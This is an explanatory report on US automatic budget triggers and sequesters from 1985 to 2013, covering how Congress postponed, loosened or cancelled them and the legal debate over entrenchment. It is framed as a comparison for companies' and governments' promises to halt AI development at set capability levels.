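# Automatic budget triggers and their political suspension: the fiscal record and what it suggests for precommitted AI halts

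## What is an automatic budget trigger, and who can switch it off?

An automatic budget trigger is a rule that obliges a government to take a set action, usually a spending cut or a penalty, once a measured budget figure passes a set limit. The United States adopted its best-known version in 1985, in the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act. Under the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact, member states can receive warnings and fines if their deficits or debts exceed set limits. Legislators write such rules because they expect to find cuts painful when the time comes, and when it does come they often vote to soften or remove the rules. Some AI companies and governments have recently made similar promises to stop training or releasing a system if it reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. Budget triggers are a useful comparison because governments have been reaching their limits for forty years,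 with real money at stake.

### The five parts of a trigger

The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, defines a trigger in *21st Century* as a measure that, when reached or exceeded, prompts a response connected to the programme. This is accurate but omits the people involved. A fuller description has five parts: the quantity measured, the limit, the official who certifies a breach, the action the breach requires, and the body that can stop it.

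The quantity a trigger measures matters because legislators control some quantities more directly than others. A deficit is the amount by which a government's spending exceeds its revenue in a year, and it grows in a recession even if legislators do nothing, because tax receipts fall and unemployment payments rise. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings measured the deficit, while its American successors measure things that Congress controls more directly. A spending cap limits what Congress provides in its yearly spending bills. The pay-as-you-go rule (PAYGO) limits the net cost of new tax and benefit laws, which the president's budget office tracks as a running total on the PAYGO scorecard. As Keith (2001) explains in *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*, a guide for members of Congress, whether PAYGO is breached depends on the scorecard balance, not the size of the deficit. Congress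 can therefore run a huge deficit without breaching PAYGO, provided that its new laws do not add to it. In 1999 the budget director confirmed that PAYGO would also continue to apply when the budget was in surplus.

The limit can be a dollar figure for each year, like the 1985 deficit targets, which began at $171.9 billion and were to reach zero by fiscal 1991. For PAYGO, the limit is zero.

Somebody then has to declare the limit broken. Under the spending caps in the amended *Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985* (Gramm-Rudman-Hollings), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress, sends its estimate to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president. OMB reports both figures and explains any difference, but only its own figure counts. The 1985 act originally gave the last word to the comptroller general, who heads the government's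 auditing office, but the Supreme Court struck that arrangement down in 1986 because Congress could remove him. The official who certifies a breach therefore now answers to a president who may badly want to avoid one. Keith describes a partial safeguard: by 2001 OMB had to base its final report on the economic assumptions in its preview report from early in the session. It had once been free to choose them in late summer, just before the October cuts.

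For the caps, the cut is due within 15 calendar days after Congress ends its session. The president signs the order, which must carry out every reduction in OMB's report without change. Apart from the courts, only Congress can stop the cut, by passing an ordinary law.

### What a sequester takes away

Each of these American rules triggers a sequester, or sequestration. The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration as a Budget Enforcement Process* (2025) describes it as the automatic, largely across-the-board cancellation of spending that Congress has already enacted.

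Which spending is cut depends on which rule is breached. Breaching a spending cap leads to cuts only in discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year in appropriations acts and which pays for the routine running of federal agencies. Breaching PAYGO leads to cuts only in mandatory spending, also called direct spending, which is set by standing law. For example, people who qualify for Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, receive it without a yearly vote.

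Budget authority is the legal permission to commit money. Outlays are the payments that follow, sometimes years later. For example, the Treasury may still be paying a shipyard five years after Congress approves a warship. The two amounts can differ widely. In November 1990, a drafting error in a foreign aid bill pushed international spending over its cap, and the resulting sequester cancelled $395 million of budget authority but saved only an estimated $191 million in outlays.

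To calculate a sequester, OMB first works out the total saving required. It then removes the exempt accounts, such as Social Security pensions and Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes), and calls what remains the sequestrable base. Dividing the total saving by this base gives a uniform percentage. That percentage applies to each programme, project and activity within an account, so a department cannot spare one project by loading the whole cut onto another. Afterwards, agencies can still move funds where the law allows, revisit contracts, or send staff home without pay.

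The bluntness is deliberate, because the threat of the sequester was supposed to force a compromise. Phil Gramm, who co-wrote the law, told a Senate hearing in 2011 that "it was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester".

### How exemptions deepen the remaining cuts

In an invented example, the law allows a deficit of $100 billion and OMB estimates $140 billion, so the excess is $40 billion. The law splits the excess equally, with $20 billion coming from defence and $20 billion from everything else. Each side has $400 billion that OMB may cut, and the example assumes for simplicity that agencies would pay out all of it within the year. The uniform percentage cut on each side is 20 ÷ 400, or 5%.

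If Congress then exempts half of the non-defence spending, the excess and the non-defence share of it stay the same. The same $20 billion has to come out of the remaining $200 billion, so the percentage cut doubles from 5% to 10%.

| Invented case | Money open to cuts | Saving required | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | $400bn | $20bn | 5% |
| Non-defence, nothing exempt | $400bn | $20bn | 5% |
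| Non-defence, half exempt | $200bn | $20bn | 10% |

Exempting a fraction *x* of one side divides the percentage cut to the rest by 1 − *x*, so exempting three quarters of the non-defence side would turn a 5% cut into a 20% cut.

A ceiling on the cut to one programme works like a partial exemption. Keith mentions a special rule that limited any Medicare cut to 4%. If the same ceiling covered half of the invented non-defence budget, that half would be cut by $8 billion, and the other $200 billion would have to be cut by $12 billion, or 6%.

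Congress wrote the same arithmetic into the real caps. If the president exempts military pay, every other account in the same defence category takes a further uniform cut to make up the lost savings. The percentage cut also rises when money is spent slowly. If only half of each dollar of budget authority would be spent this year, OMB must cancel $40 billion of authority to save $20 billion in outlays, and the 5% cut in the example becomes 10% even with no exemptions.

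An exemption of this kind leaves the total saving unchanged, so the people still covered each bear a larger share and have more reason to ask Congress for relief.

### Ways of switching a trigger off

Legislators who want to avoid the triggered action have several tools, and Keith's history of American sequesters up to 2001 includes examples of most of them.

- They can cancel the cut, as Congress did in April 1991 when it rescinded the foreign aid sequester five months after the president had ordered it.
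- They can postpone it, as Congress did in the autumn of 1990, when a series of stopgap funding laws held back that year's sequester orders until 5 November.
- They can loosen the limit, as Congress did in 2000 when it raised the fiscal 2001 caps so that its remaining spending bills would fit underneath.
- They can exempt items, either by shielding a programme from the cut or by keeping a cost out of the count, as when Congress told OMB not to enter certain tax and benefit changes in a fiscal 2000 spending law on the PAYGO scorecard.
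- They can reset the count, as Congress did for fiscal 2001 when it ordered OMB to change a $10.5 billion scorecard balance to zero and so prevented a sequester.
- They can use an escape clause, such as the section of the 1985 act headed "Suspension in the event of war or low growth".

The escape clause is part of the rule, and everything else on the list is an override. Lawmakers write the escape clause before anyone knows who will need it, and they state when it applies. A government that suspends cuts in wartime under such a clause is obeying the law as passed. An override needs only enough votes, whatever the circumstances, and the people casting them already know which programmes are about to lose money.

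The line is less clear in practice, because somebody has to decide whether the circumstances hold. US spending caps rise automatically to make room for emergency spending. Congress now defines an emergency quite strictly, as a need that is sudden, urgent, unforeseen and temporary and that involves a threat to life, property or national security. But the cap goes up once Congress attaches the label and the president agrees, so the people who judge whether there is an emergency are the same people who want to spend the money. In April 1991 Congress and President George H. W. Bush approved two bills, one of them for the Gulf War, worth about $45.3 billion in new budget authority. Of that, $44.0 billion carried the emergency label and broke no limit. The rest included enough ordinary domestic spending to break the domestic cap by about $2 million, and a sequester took back $2.4 million. Emergency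 clauses are meant for events like wars, so this was hardly evasion, but a clause that wide depends heavily on Congress and the president using the label honestly.

### Can a legislature bind the next one?

All the overrides are legally possible because a new statute can change an old one. The U.S. Supreme Court (2012) restated this principle in *Dorsey v. United States*, a case about prison sentences for crack cocaine. Statutes enacted by one Congress cannot bind a later Congress, which remains free to repeal them, modify them, or exempt a new law from them. The later Congress need not do so explicitly, because the courts will accept a clear enough implication.

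*Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) defines entrenchment as enacting statutes or internal rules that bind later legislative action in the same form. Its example is a ban on bicycles in a park that only a two-thirds majority may repeal. A later simple majority could repeal the two-thirds requirement first and then the ban, so repealing the requirement must also take two thirds. A budget trigger built that way would require two thirds of Congress to cancel a sequester, and two thirds to change that rule.

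No American budget trigger has been built that way, and the conventional view is that none validly could be. Posner and Vermeule want to abandon the prohibition on doing so. Their best argument for budget purposes is that legislators may want to bind themselves because they distrust their own future choices. All members of Congress may agree that some military bases should close, while each expects to give in to local voters when the list names a base in their own area. They could all be better off if they bound themselves beforehand.

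The obvious objection to a rule that binds later legislatures is that it lets an old majority rule over a new one, which may have learned something since. Posner and Vermeule reply that every law burdens later legislatures. If today's majority replaces a park's smooth paths with gravel, it keeps bicycles out for years, and nobody thinks this unconstitutional. The comparison is imperfect because a later majority that cares enough can pay to repave the paths, but a 51% majority can't get past a two-thirds rule however much it is willing to spend.

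A later majority could also evade the bicycle ban by leaving it in place and ordering the park police to ignore cyclists. In budgeting, it could label spending as an emergency or order that a cost not be counted. Posner and Vermeule answer that courts routinely deal with disguised conflicts between laws. But they take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes against later legislatures, and without a court the legislature would be judging its own evasions.

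Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, rejected the proposal, arguing that the original meaning of the Constitution forbids entrenchment and that allowing it would in effect let a bare majority amend the Constitution. Both sides cite James Madison, the Constitution's leading drafter, in support. Rappaport and McGinnis would allow entrenchment mainly where a measure must pass by the same supermajority later needed to repeal it. By that test, a trigger that passed with 51% of the vote but required 67% for repeal would be illegitimate. Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) published a separate reply, *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*. Nine years later, in *Dorsey*, the Court repeated the traditional rule without any sign of doubt.

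Posner and Vermeule insist that Gramm-Rudman-Hollings was never entrenched in this legal sense, because a simple majority could raise its deficit limits, and did. Yet elsewhere in the same paper they call it a weak form of entrenchment, because it made backing out harder by giving the job to an agency outside Congress. The two descriptions are consistent if the first is about law and the second about politics. Paul Kahn, a law professor who attacked the act in 1986, complained that a later majority might be willing to exceed the limits but unwilling to be seen overriding them. The act's supporters saw that reluctance as an advantage. Levinson and Sachs (2015) later examined functional entrenchment more broadly, meaning arrangements that make a policy hard to reverse without any formal bar, and questioned the case for policing only the formal kind.

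Giving a trigger higher legal status does stop a simple majority from switching it off. Amending the US Constitution takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so Congress could not remove a deficit limit written there through a December spending bill. A treaty adds less protection. The Senate consents to one by a two-thirds vote, and Posner and Vermeule note that Congress cannot use an ordinary law to cancel what the United States owes other countries under it. EU member states must keep their national laws in line with EU law indefinitely, so no single parliament can vote away the limits behind the Stability and Growth Pact. The power to relax them lies with the Union's institutions and the member governments acting together. A government bound in this way can still break the limit, but it cannot make the breach lawful on its own.

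## How did Gramm-Rudman-Hollings work, and what happened each time it came due?

Gramm-Rudman-Hollings was an ordinary law, not backed by a treaty or constitutional clause. Congress passed it in December 1985 and could rewrite it by passing another, as it did in 1987 and 1990. Presidents ordered cuts under its deficit targets for four fiscal years (1986, 1988, 1990 and 1991), and only the first and smallest of those cuts survived intact.

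The law came out of a budget stalemate. By fiscal 1985 the deficit had reached $212 billion, or 5.1% of national output. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), President Ronald Reagan then proposed cuts to domestic programmes, a large rise in defence spending and a $180 billion deficit. House Democrats disliked the combination, and Senate Republicans thought the deficit too high. After seven months the two chambers settled on a deficit of $171.9 billion for fiscal 1986, which depended on $55.5 billion of savings they had yet to pass. That autumn they also had to pass a bill raising the legal limit on federal debt. Senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings attached their plan to that bill, which was must-pass, meaning its failure would cause immediate harm.

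Their plan set a maximum deficit for each of six years, starting at the agreed $171.9 billion, dropping to $144 billion for fiscal 1987 and then falling by $36 billion a year to zero in fiscal 1991. It specified no savings, so Congress and the president had to work out how to meet these limits. If they failed, a sequester would follow.

### From the August estimate to the October order

On 15 August each year, CBO and OMB estimated revenue and spending for the fiscal year starting 1 October, under the laws then in force. On 20 August they issued a joint report, averaging their figures where they disagreed. The comptroller general reviewed it and sent his own report to the president on 25 August, and the president issued a first order by 1 September. From 1 October, agencies had to withhold the money the order covered. Congress could still pass savings in September, and the two offices then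 added them to a revised report that kept the August economic assumptions. The president issued the final order on 15 October.

For fiscal 1987 to 1990, the act allowed the deficit estimate to exceed the target by up to $10 billion. If the estimate went beyond that margin, the sequester had to remove the whole excess over the target. With a target of $144 billion, an estimate of $154 billion triggered no cuts, while an estimate of $155 billion triggered $11 billion in cuts. Legislators close to the line therefore had a strong incentive to lower the estimate by another billion or two however they could.

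Half of the savings came from defence and half from everything else. Penner (1986), then the director of CBO, gave a House subcommittee an example in which the excess was $16.6 billion, so each half had to supply $8.3 billion. Cancelling automatic increases in federal pensions would save about $0.6 billion on each side, and special rules for Medicare and a few other programmes would save another $1.5 billion on the non-defence side. That left $7.7 billion to cut from $173.0 billion of defence outlays, or 4.5%, and $6.2 billion to cut from $109.6 billion of other outlays, or 5.7%. Every further $10 billion of excess would add about 3 percentage points to the defence cut and 4.5 to the non-defence cut. Penner warned that deficit estimates often moved by tens of billions of dollars within six months, so a new economic forecast could double the cuts without any vote in Congress.

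The non-defence base was smaller because Congress had exempted so many programmes, including Social Security, Medicaid, food stamps and veterans' pensions. The act capped Medicare cuts at 1% in the first year and 2% afterwards. The Congressional Research Service records two complaints about this design. One was that a programme Congress had already cut in its ordinary bills could be cut again because other programmes had grown. The other was that supporters of exempt programmes had less reason to bargain, since a sequester would not affect those programmes.

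The act also had an escape clause for war and recession. The recession part could be used if OMB or CBO forecast two consecutive quarters of falling output, or if the Commerce Department reported two consecutive quarters of real growth below 1%. Even then, the targets stayed in force unless Congress passed and the president signed a joint resolution suspending them for that year or permanently. The resolution could not stop a sequester that had already taken effect.

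### *Bowsher v. Synar* and the fallback procedure

Opponents sued as soon as Reagan signed the act. A special three-judge court ruled against it on 7 February 1986, and the Supreme Court agreed on 7 July, by seven votes to two, in *Bowsher v. Synar*. The Court's objection concerned the comptroller general, whose removal only Congress can begin, by impeachment or by a joint resolution. The Court held that Congress cannot keep that power over an official who carries out the laws, because Congress would then in practice be executing the laws itself. The act's defenders argued that the president nominates comptrollers general and that they work independently, but the Court rejected the argument about independence.

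Congress had expected a challenge and had written a substitute procedure into the act. CBO and OMB would send their joint report to a temporary committee of all the members of the House and Senate budget committees. The committee had five days to turn the report into a joint resolution, and both houses had to vote on it within another five days. Cuts would follow only if both houses passed the resolution and the president signed it, whereas under the original procedure cuts took effect unless Congress acted to stop them.

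Stanley Collender, a budget analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Balanced Budget Proves Elusive*, thought that the ruling "changed everything" and that the law would otherwise have worked. But Congress kept the one sequester it had already faced even after the ruling made it optional, which gives some reason to doubt him.

### Fiscal 1986: a cut of known size

Fiscal 1986 was already more than two months old when Reagan signed the act, which was triggered at once. Keith (2000) describes what followed in *The Sequestration Process and Across-the-Board Spending Cuts for FY2000*. On 15 January 1986 CBO and OMB put the deficit at $220.5 billion, $48.6 billion over the target. But the act limited that year's saving to $11.7 billion. Defence programmes lost 4.9% and other programmes 4.3%. Reagan signed the order on 1 February, and the cuts took effect on 1 March.

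Some House members wanted their committees to choose the cuts instead. Robert Walker, a Pennsylvania Republican, said voters had not sent members to Washington "to sit on our duffs" until the order took effect, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Leon Panetta, a California Democrat, replied that the committees already had enough to do preparing for the next round. Walker's motion failed, and the automatic cuts went ahead.

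The July ruling invalidated Reagan's order, but the courts delayed the effect of their judgments so that Congress could use the fallback. On 17 July both houses voted to restore the cuts, the House by 339 to 72, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Reaffirms '86 Spending Cutbacks High Court Rejected*. Reagan signed the resolution, U.S. Congress' *H.J. Res. 672* (1986), on 31 July. It applied retroactively from 1 March, so the cuts had an unbroken legal basis.

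Congress had several reasons to keep this sequester. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, suggests in its history *Origins of the Sequester* that members were willing to accept the cuts because they had known the maximum size when they voted for the act. GAO testified in *The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985* (1986) that agencies had managed with little disruption by freezing hiring, postponing purchases and restricting travel. By July the agencies had lived with the cuts for four and a half months, so a vote to keep them changed nothing in practice. Dropping them would also have made the next target harder to reach, adding $15 billion to $20 billion to the fiscal 1987 deficit by the estimate of William Gray, who chaired the House Budget Committee.

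The savings held, and the deficit still came to $221.2 billion, almost $50 billion above the target.

### Fiscal 1987: no sequester was due

For fiscal 1987 there was no limit on the size of the sequester. In August 1986 OMB expected a deficit of $156.2 billion and CBO expected $170.6 billion. Their average, $163.4 billion, was $19.4 billion over the target. In September, Penner told the temporary joint committee that Congress could either remove $9.4 billion itself, which would bring the deficit within the $10 billion margin, or vote for across-the-board cuts of the full $19.4 billion. Those cuts would take 5.6% from defence programmes and 7.6% from others, on top of the 1986 cuts.

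With congressional elections less than two months away, neither chamber wanted to vote on across-the-board cuts. The Senate passed a $13.3 billion package of alternatives, 88 to 7. Even its supporters saw it as budgetary sleight of hand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meets Gramm-Rudman Deadline to Avoid Painful Vote*. The House then passed a $15 billion version, 309 to 106.

The Bipartisan Policy Center writes that Congress closed part of the gap and then passed a law "turning off" the sequester. Keith, however, says no sequester was required, because a reconciliation act (a single bill combining many tax and spending changes) and other new laws brought the estimate to $3 billion below the $154 billion threshold.

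The legal record supports Keith. An estimate of about $151 billion was inside the margin, so the act required no cut. After *Bowsher*, Congress also had no automatic sequester to turn off, because an order for fiscal 1987 could exist only if both houses passed a resolution and Reagan signed it. The think tank cites a Congressional Research Service report on statutory budget controls, but the Service's 2011 report of that name mentions no cancelled sequester for that year. The confusion may come from the margin, since the estimate was still about $7 billion over the $144 billion target and the act let that excess stand.

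The Bipartisan Policy Center has a stronger case when it calls the savings limited, since many were one-time receipts or changes in timing. Yet the deficit was only about $5 billion over the target, while analysts and many congressmen had expected one nearer $180 billion. That year's tax reform helped, raising more revenue than the old law would have in fiscal 1987 but less in the two years after. In September 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Sends $9.4-Billion Budget Cut to Congress* reported that the room laughed when a senator asked James Miller, the budget director, how he intended to reach the next target of $108 billion and he answered, "With difficulty."

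### Why one estimate a year invited gimmicks

Under the act, whether a budget met its deficit target depended on an estimate made before or just after the fiscal year began. Nobody had to compare the actual deficit with the target after the year ended and make up the difference. Legislators could therefore comply by changing what the estimate counted.

The Los Angeles Times' *'87 Deficit Cuts Passed by House in 'Magic Act'* (1986) explains a clear example from that year's House package. The Treasury owed local governments $680 million in October, at the start of fiscal 1987. The House moved the payment five days earlier, into fiscal 1986. Local governments received the same money and the Treasury borrowed the same amount, but the fiscal 1987 deficit fell by $680 million. The payment added to the fiscal 1986 deficit instead, and the act had no further penalty to impose for that year.

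Selling assets had a similar effect. The House bill counted $7 billion from selling government loans to private buyers, although the Treasury would lose the repayments in later years. It counted another $2.1 billion from selling Conrail, a state-owned freight railway for which Congress had spent years seeking an acceptable buyer. It also claimed an untested $2.4 billion from stricter tax enforcement.

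Congress later closed part of this gap. The Congressional Budget Office's *Initial Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1991* (1990) notes that the amended act no longer counted most asset sales, early loan repayments or shifts between neighbouring years as savings. But legislators had other ways to improve the figures. *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester* (Mitchell, 1990), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists several even though it defends the law. In 1989 Congress moved the Postal Service outside the main budget and claimed $1.7 billion in savings, while the Treasury borrowed just as much as before. After the final October estimate, Congress could also approve more spending for the same year without setting off another sequester, and the only substantial obstacle was a Senate rule requiring 60 votes.

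Optimistic forecasts could reduce the sequester more than any of these devices could. If OMB expected strong growth, it also expected more tax revenue, which shrank or eliminated the sequester.

### Fiscal 1988: easier targets and a two-month sequester

By August 1987 the fallback was the only procedure left, and CBO and OMB estimated a fiscal 1988 deficit of $153.4 billion against a target of $108 billion. Congress put off voting on a sequester and rewrote the act, again as part of a bill to raise the debt limit. Reagan signed the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Reaffirmation Act on 29 September.

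The new law gave control of the trigger to the director of OMB, who answers to the president, and so met the objection in *Bowsher*. The director had to give CBO's report "due regard", use its technical assumptions and explain any differences. The law made sequesters automatic again and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from fiscal 1991 to fiscal 1993.

| Fiscal year | Target in the 1985 act | Target in the 1987 act |
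|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $171.9bn | |
| 1987 | $144bn | |
| 1988 | $108bn | $144bn |
| 1989 | $72bn | $136bn |
| 1990 | $36bn | $100bn |
| 1991 | $0 | $64bn |
| 1992 | | $28bn |
| 1993 | | $0 |

Congress restored the trigger and postponed most of the deficit reduction in the same law. It raised the fiscal 1988 deficit target by $36 billion and set the fiscal 1989 target only $8 billion below the new 1988 level.

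OMB estimated a deficit of $163.0 billion that October, above even the easier target, and Reagan issued an initial order on 20 October. The final order, a month later, required savings of $20.0 billion. It cut defence programmes by 10.5%, with military pay exempt, and other programmes by 8.5%.

On the day of that final order, negotiators for Congress and the White House agreed on a substitute worth about $76 billion over two years, with $30 billion of it in fiscal 1988. Congress passed the laws on 22 December, cancelled both orders and gave agencies their money back. CBO estimated that the new laws would save $34 billion in fiscal 1988, compared with $20 billion from the automatic cuts they replaced. The actual deficit that year was $155.1 billion, about $11 billion above the new target and $47 billion above the original one.

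There was no sequester in fiscal 1989 because the estimated deficit was $0.5 billion below the $146 billion threshold. That estimate exceeded the original target by more than $70 billion. The actual deficit exceeded even the revised target by about $17 billion.

### Fiscal 1990: most of the cut disappears

In August 1989 OMB estimated a deficit of $116.2 billion, only $6.2 billion above the threshold for a sequester. Because the law required cutting the whole excess over the deficit target, President George H. W. Bush's final order of 16 October cut $16.1 billion. Defence programmes, this time including military pay, lost 4.3%, and other programmes lost 5.3%.

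Congress then passed a reconciliation act that kept the sequester but reduced it, and Bush issued a new order for $5.75 billion on 27 December. CBO calculated that a crediting rule in the 1985 act would lower the real saving to $4.55 billion. The reduced sequester and the other savings in the new laws were supposed to bring the deficit just under $110 billion, the threshold for further cuts. Congress had again aimed for the threshold instead of the $100 billion target.

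Within weeks OMB raised the estimate to $122 billion, and the actual deficit reached $220.4 billion, more than $120 billion over the target. Even if the full $16.1 billion cut had survived, it would have closed less than a seventh of that gap.

### Fiscal 1991: a sequester too large to carry out

For fiscal 1991 the deficit target was $64 billion. In August 1990 CBO estimated a deficit of $165.2 billion, which would have required cuts of 41.8% in defence programmes and 38.0% in others. OMB's estimate determined the cuts, and its lower October figure of $147.3 billion still required cuts of 34.7% and 31.6%.

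The percentages were so high because exemptions left only about a fifth of federal outlays open to across-the-board cuts, by CBO's calculation. Bush had also used his power to exempt military pay, which removed $77 billion from the defence spending that could be cut. On CBO's figures, this raised the cut to the rest of defence from 25% to 41.8%. Neither agency's estimate included enough money to rescue hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations (lenders that specialised in home mortgages). Including it would have pushed CBO's projection above $230 billion.

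The recession clause could not be used that August. The economy had grown at annual rates of 1.7% and 1.2% in the first two quarters of 1990, just above the 1% threshold, and CBO did not yet forecast falling output, although it warned that the risk had increased.

Bush issued his orders on 25 August and 15 October, but Congress kept them from taking effect by passing stopgap funding laws. Meanwhile, he and congressional leaders negotiated at Andrews Air Force Base and agreed on about $500 billion of deficit reduction over five years. On 5 November Bush signed the resulting law, which also rescinded both orders. It contained the Budget Enforcement Act, which replaced the fixed deficit targets with spending caps and the PAYGO rule.

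Lawmakers kept deficit targets in the statute until fiscal 1995 but adjusted them for changes in the economy, so a recession could no longer set off a cut by itself. Congress could not breach the adjusted targets while obeying the caps and PAYGO. The 1985 act had relied on the threat of a sequester to make later Congresses find the savings it promised, whereas in 1990 Congress passed the savings first and used the sequester to protect them.

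The foreign aid sequester of November 1990 and the tiny domestic one of April 1991 came under the new caps, and both were accidents. The comptroller general later concluded that OMB had miscounted $26 million and that the domestic cut had been unnecessary.

### Did the threat work?

Judged by its deficit targets, the act failed. Keith (2004) calculates in *Budget Sequesters* that the actual deficit exceeded the target by about $60 billion on average in the three years when a deficit-target sequester took effect. The misses were about $49 billion, $11 billion and, in fiscal 1990, $120 billion, which was two thirds of the total. Against the original 1985 targets, the average miss would have been about $94 billion.

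| Fiscal year | Target in force | Estimate used | Sequester ordered | Sequester that survived | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $171.9bn | $220.5bn | $11.7bn | $11.7bn | $221.2bn |
| 1987 | $144bn | about $151bn | none | none | about $149bn |
| 1988 | $144bn | $164.0bn | $20.0bn | none | $155.1bn |
| 1989 | $136bn | $145.5bn | none | none | about $153bn |
| 1990 | $100bn | $116.1bn | $16.1bn | $4.55bn | $220.4bn |
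| 1991 | $64bn, then replaced | $147.3bn | $83.3bn | none | |

Gramm rejected this way of judging the law. In his 2011 account, the objective was "to have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action". By that standard, the threat works when Congress replaces the sequester with a better deal, and the sequester takes effect only when bargaining fails. He had already argued in 1986 that the law was working because discretionary spending, which had grown by an average of 11.2% in the previous ten election years, would now fall slightly. The act also made it harder for senators to add costly amendments to bills, and many on Capitol Hill thought this had kept extra tax breaks out of the 1986 tax reform.

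Mitchell made a broader case in April 1990. Inflation-adjusted federal spending had grown by 4% a year in the first half of the 1980s and by 1.4% a year since the act. The deficit had fallen from $212 billion in fiscal 1985 to an expected $123.8 billion in fiscal 1990. CBO had once forecast $296 billion for that year. But fiscal 1990 ended with a deficit of $220.4 billion, higher in dollars than when the act began. That was still below the old forecast, though the act was not responsible for the whole difference. In 1986 CBO had attributed more than three quarters of the next year's expected improvement to outside forces such as economic growth and low interest rates.

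The best evidence that Gramm-Rudman-Hollings worked is the 1990 budget agreement. The Bipartisan Policy Center concedes that the sequester was "not always the most convincing of sticks", but credits the growing threat of cuts with forcing that deal. The timing fits, since leaders agreed on a far larger package than in 1987 while agencies faced cuts of about a third in October. But the weakening economy and the cost of the savings and loan rescue also pushed leaders towards a deal, and we can't separate their effects from the sequester's with only one case.

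In 1987 Congress replaced a $20 billion sequester with savings that CBO put at $34 billion. In 1990 it replaced one of about $83 billion with roughly $500 billion in savings over five years. Both trades support Gramm's view. In 1989, when the sequester was modest and the projected deficit was only $6 billion above the threshold, Congress settled for less than the automatic cut would have saved. The threat seems to have worked best when the cuts were too large for either party to accept. But cuts that large also made members want to get rid of the targets, and Congress abolished them within two months of the largest sequester order.

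## What did the 2013 sequester cut, and how was it relaxed?

The spending caps that Congress adopted in 1990 expired in 2002. Congress brought them back in the Budget Control Act of 2011 and added a second set of automatic cuts. These began in March 2013 with an order cancelling $85.3 billion. Eight weeks later Congress voted to ease the effects on air travellers, and by 2019 it had raised the caps four times. The yearly cuts to mandatory spending, including a 2% cut to most Medicare payments, are still in effect in late 2026.

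### A trigger set off by failure to agree

In the summer of 2011 the government was close to its legal debt limit, after three years in which deficits had averaged 9% of national output. President Barack Obama and congressional leaders agreed to raise the limit by up to $2.4 trillion in exchange for savings of a similar size over ten years. Caps on discretionary spending for fiscal 2012 to 2021 would save about $917 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* (2026). A joint select committee of senators and representatives was to propose at least $1.5 trillion in further savings. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of savings by 15 January 2012, automatic cuts would begin a year later.

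The 2011 trigger depended on whether Congress had passed a law by a certain date, not on a deficit forecast as under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings. The size of the cut was also fixed in advance, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* (2015) notes that it would stay the same whether later deficits were larger or smaller than expected.

The act subtracted 18%, or $216 billion, from the $1.2 trillion to account for the interest the government would save by borrowing less. Dividing the remaining $984 billion by the nine fiscal years from 2013 to 2021 gave $109.3 billion in cuts a year, half from defence and half from everything else. The main benefit programmes exempt in 1985 were exempt again, and most Medicare payments could lose no more than 2%.

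Because the cut was split evenly, neither party could protect the spending it cared about most by letting the deadline pass. OMB later told Congress that the sequester was "a blunt and indiscriminate instrument" and "was never intended to be implemented". But on 21 November 2011 the committee's co-chairs announced that they could not agree on a plan.

### From $109.3 billion to $80.5 billion

The first cuts were due on 2 January 2013. The American Taxpayer Relief Act, passed at the start of that month, postponed them to 1 March and reduced them by $24 billion, or two months' worth. Congress paid for half of the delay by lowering the spending caps for 2013 and 2014 by $12 billion in total. The other half came from letting savers move money between types of retirement account. Those who did so paid income tax immediately instead of in retirement, so much of the new revenue was tax that the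 Treasury would otherwise have collected later.

The extra two months did not produce a deal, and each party accused the other of blocking its alternative. In the House debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Reducing Flight Delays Act of 2013* (2013), Tom Latham, an Iowa Republican, said the House had twice passed bills replacing the sequester with targeted cuts of equal size, and that the Senate had never considered them. Steny Hoyer, a Maryland Democrat, replied that House Republicans had four times refused to allow a vote on an amendment that would have prevented the sequester.

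On 1 March 2013 Obama ordered the sequester, which cut $85.3 billion. About $68 billion of this came from discretionary spending and about $11 billion from Medicare. Relative to the caps, defence discretionary spending fell by 7.8% and other discretionary spending by 5.0%. Most non-defence mandatory programmes other than Medicare lost 5.1%. A full-year spending law on 26 March then reduced the total cut to $80.5 billion.

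The 1990 order was for a similar sum, but it took about a third from a much smaller budget, and Congress replaced it within weeks. The 2013 cuts were painful but bearable, and Congress let them happen. Size may not fully explain the difference, since David Price, a North Carolina Democrat, blamed the failure to agree on Republican opposition to higher taxes.

### What agencies cut

GAO's *2013 Sequestration* (2014), the first of its two reviews of the effects, covered 23 agencies and found that seven of them had furloughed more than 770,000 employees for one to seven days without pay. Nineteen agencies limited hiring, 19 cut training and 20 cut travel. Sixteen reduced or delayed contracts or grants for their main work. Agencies also gave out less money for education, housing, nutrition and scientific research, and postponed computer and building projects.

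GAO's *2013 Sequestration* (2014), published two months later under the same main title, examined a few agencies more closely. Local housing authorities helped about 41,000 (2.2%) fewer very poor households with their rent than in 2012. Border officials could not afford enough overtime to staff every inspection booth, and the average wait for international passengers at one airport rose from 20.9 to 26.8 minutes. Medicare's administrators planned to inspect psychiatric hospitals every four or five years instead of every three. One school district reported two or three more pupils in the average elementary class.

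Officials softened the cuts mainly by choosing what to postpone. The armed forces protected training for troops who were deployed or about to deploy and cancelled exercises for others. Agencies moved money within accounts, and between accounts where the law allowed, and spent balances left over from earlier years. Some state agencies used their own money to keep inspecting health facilities. GAO warned that agencies might have less flexibility in later years, since leftover balances run out and agencies cannot postpone building repairs forever.

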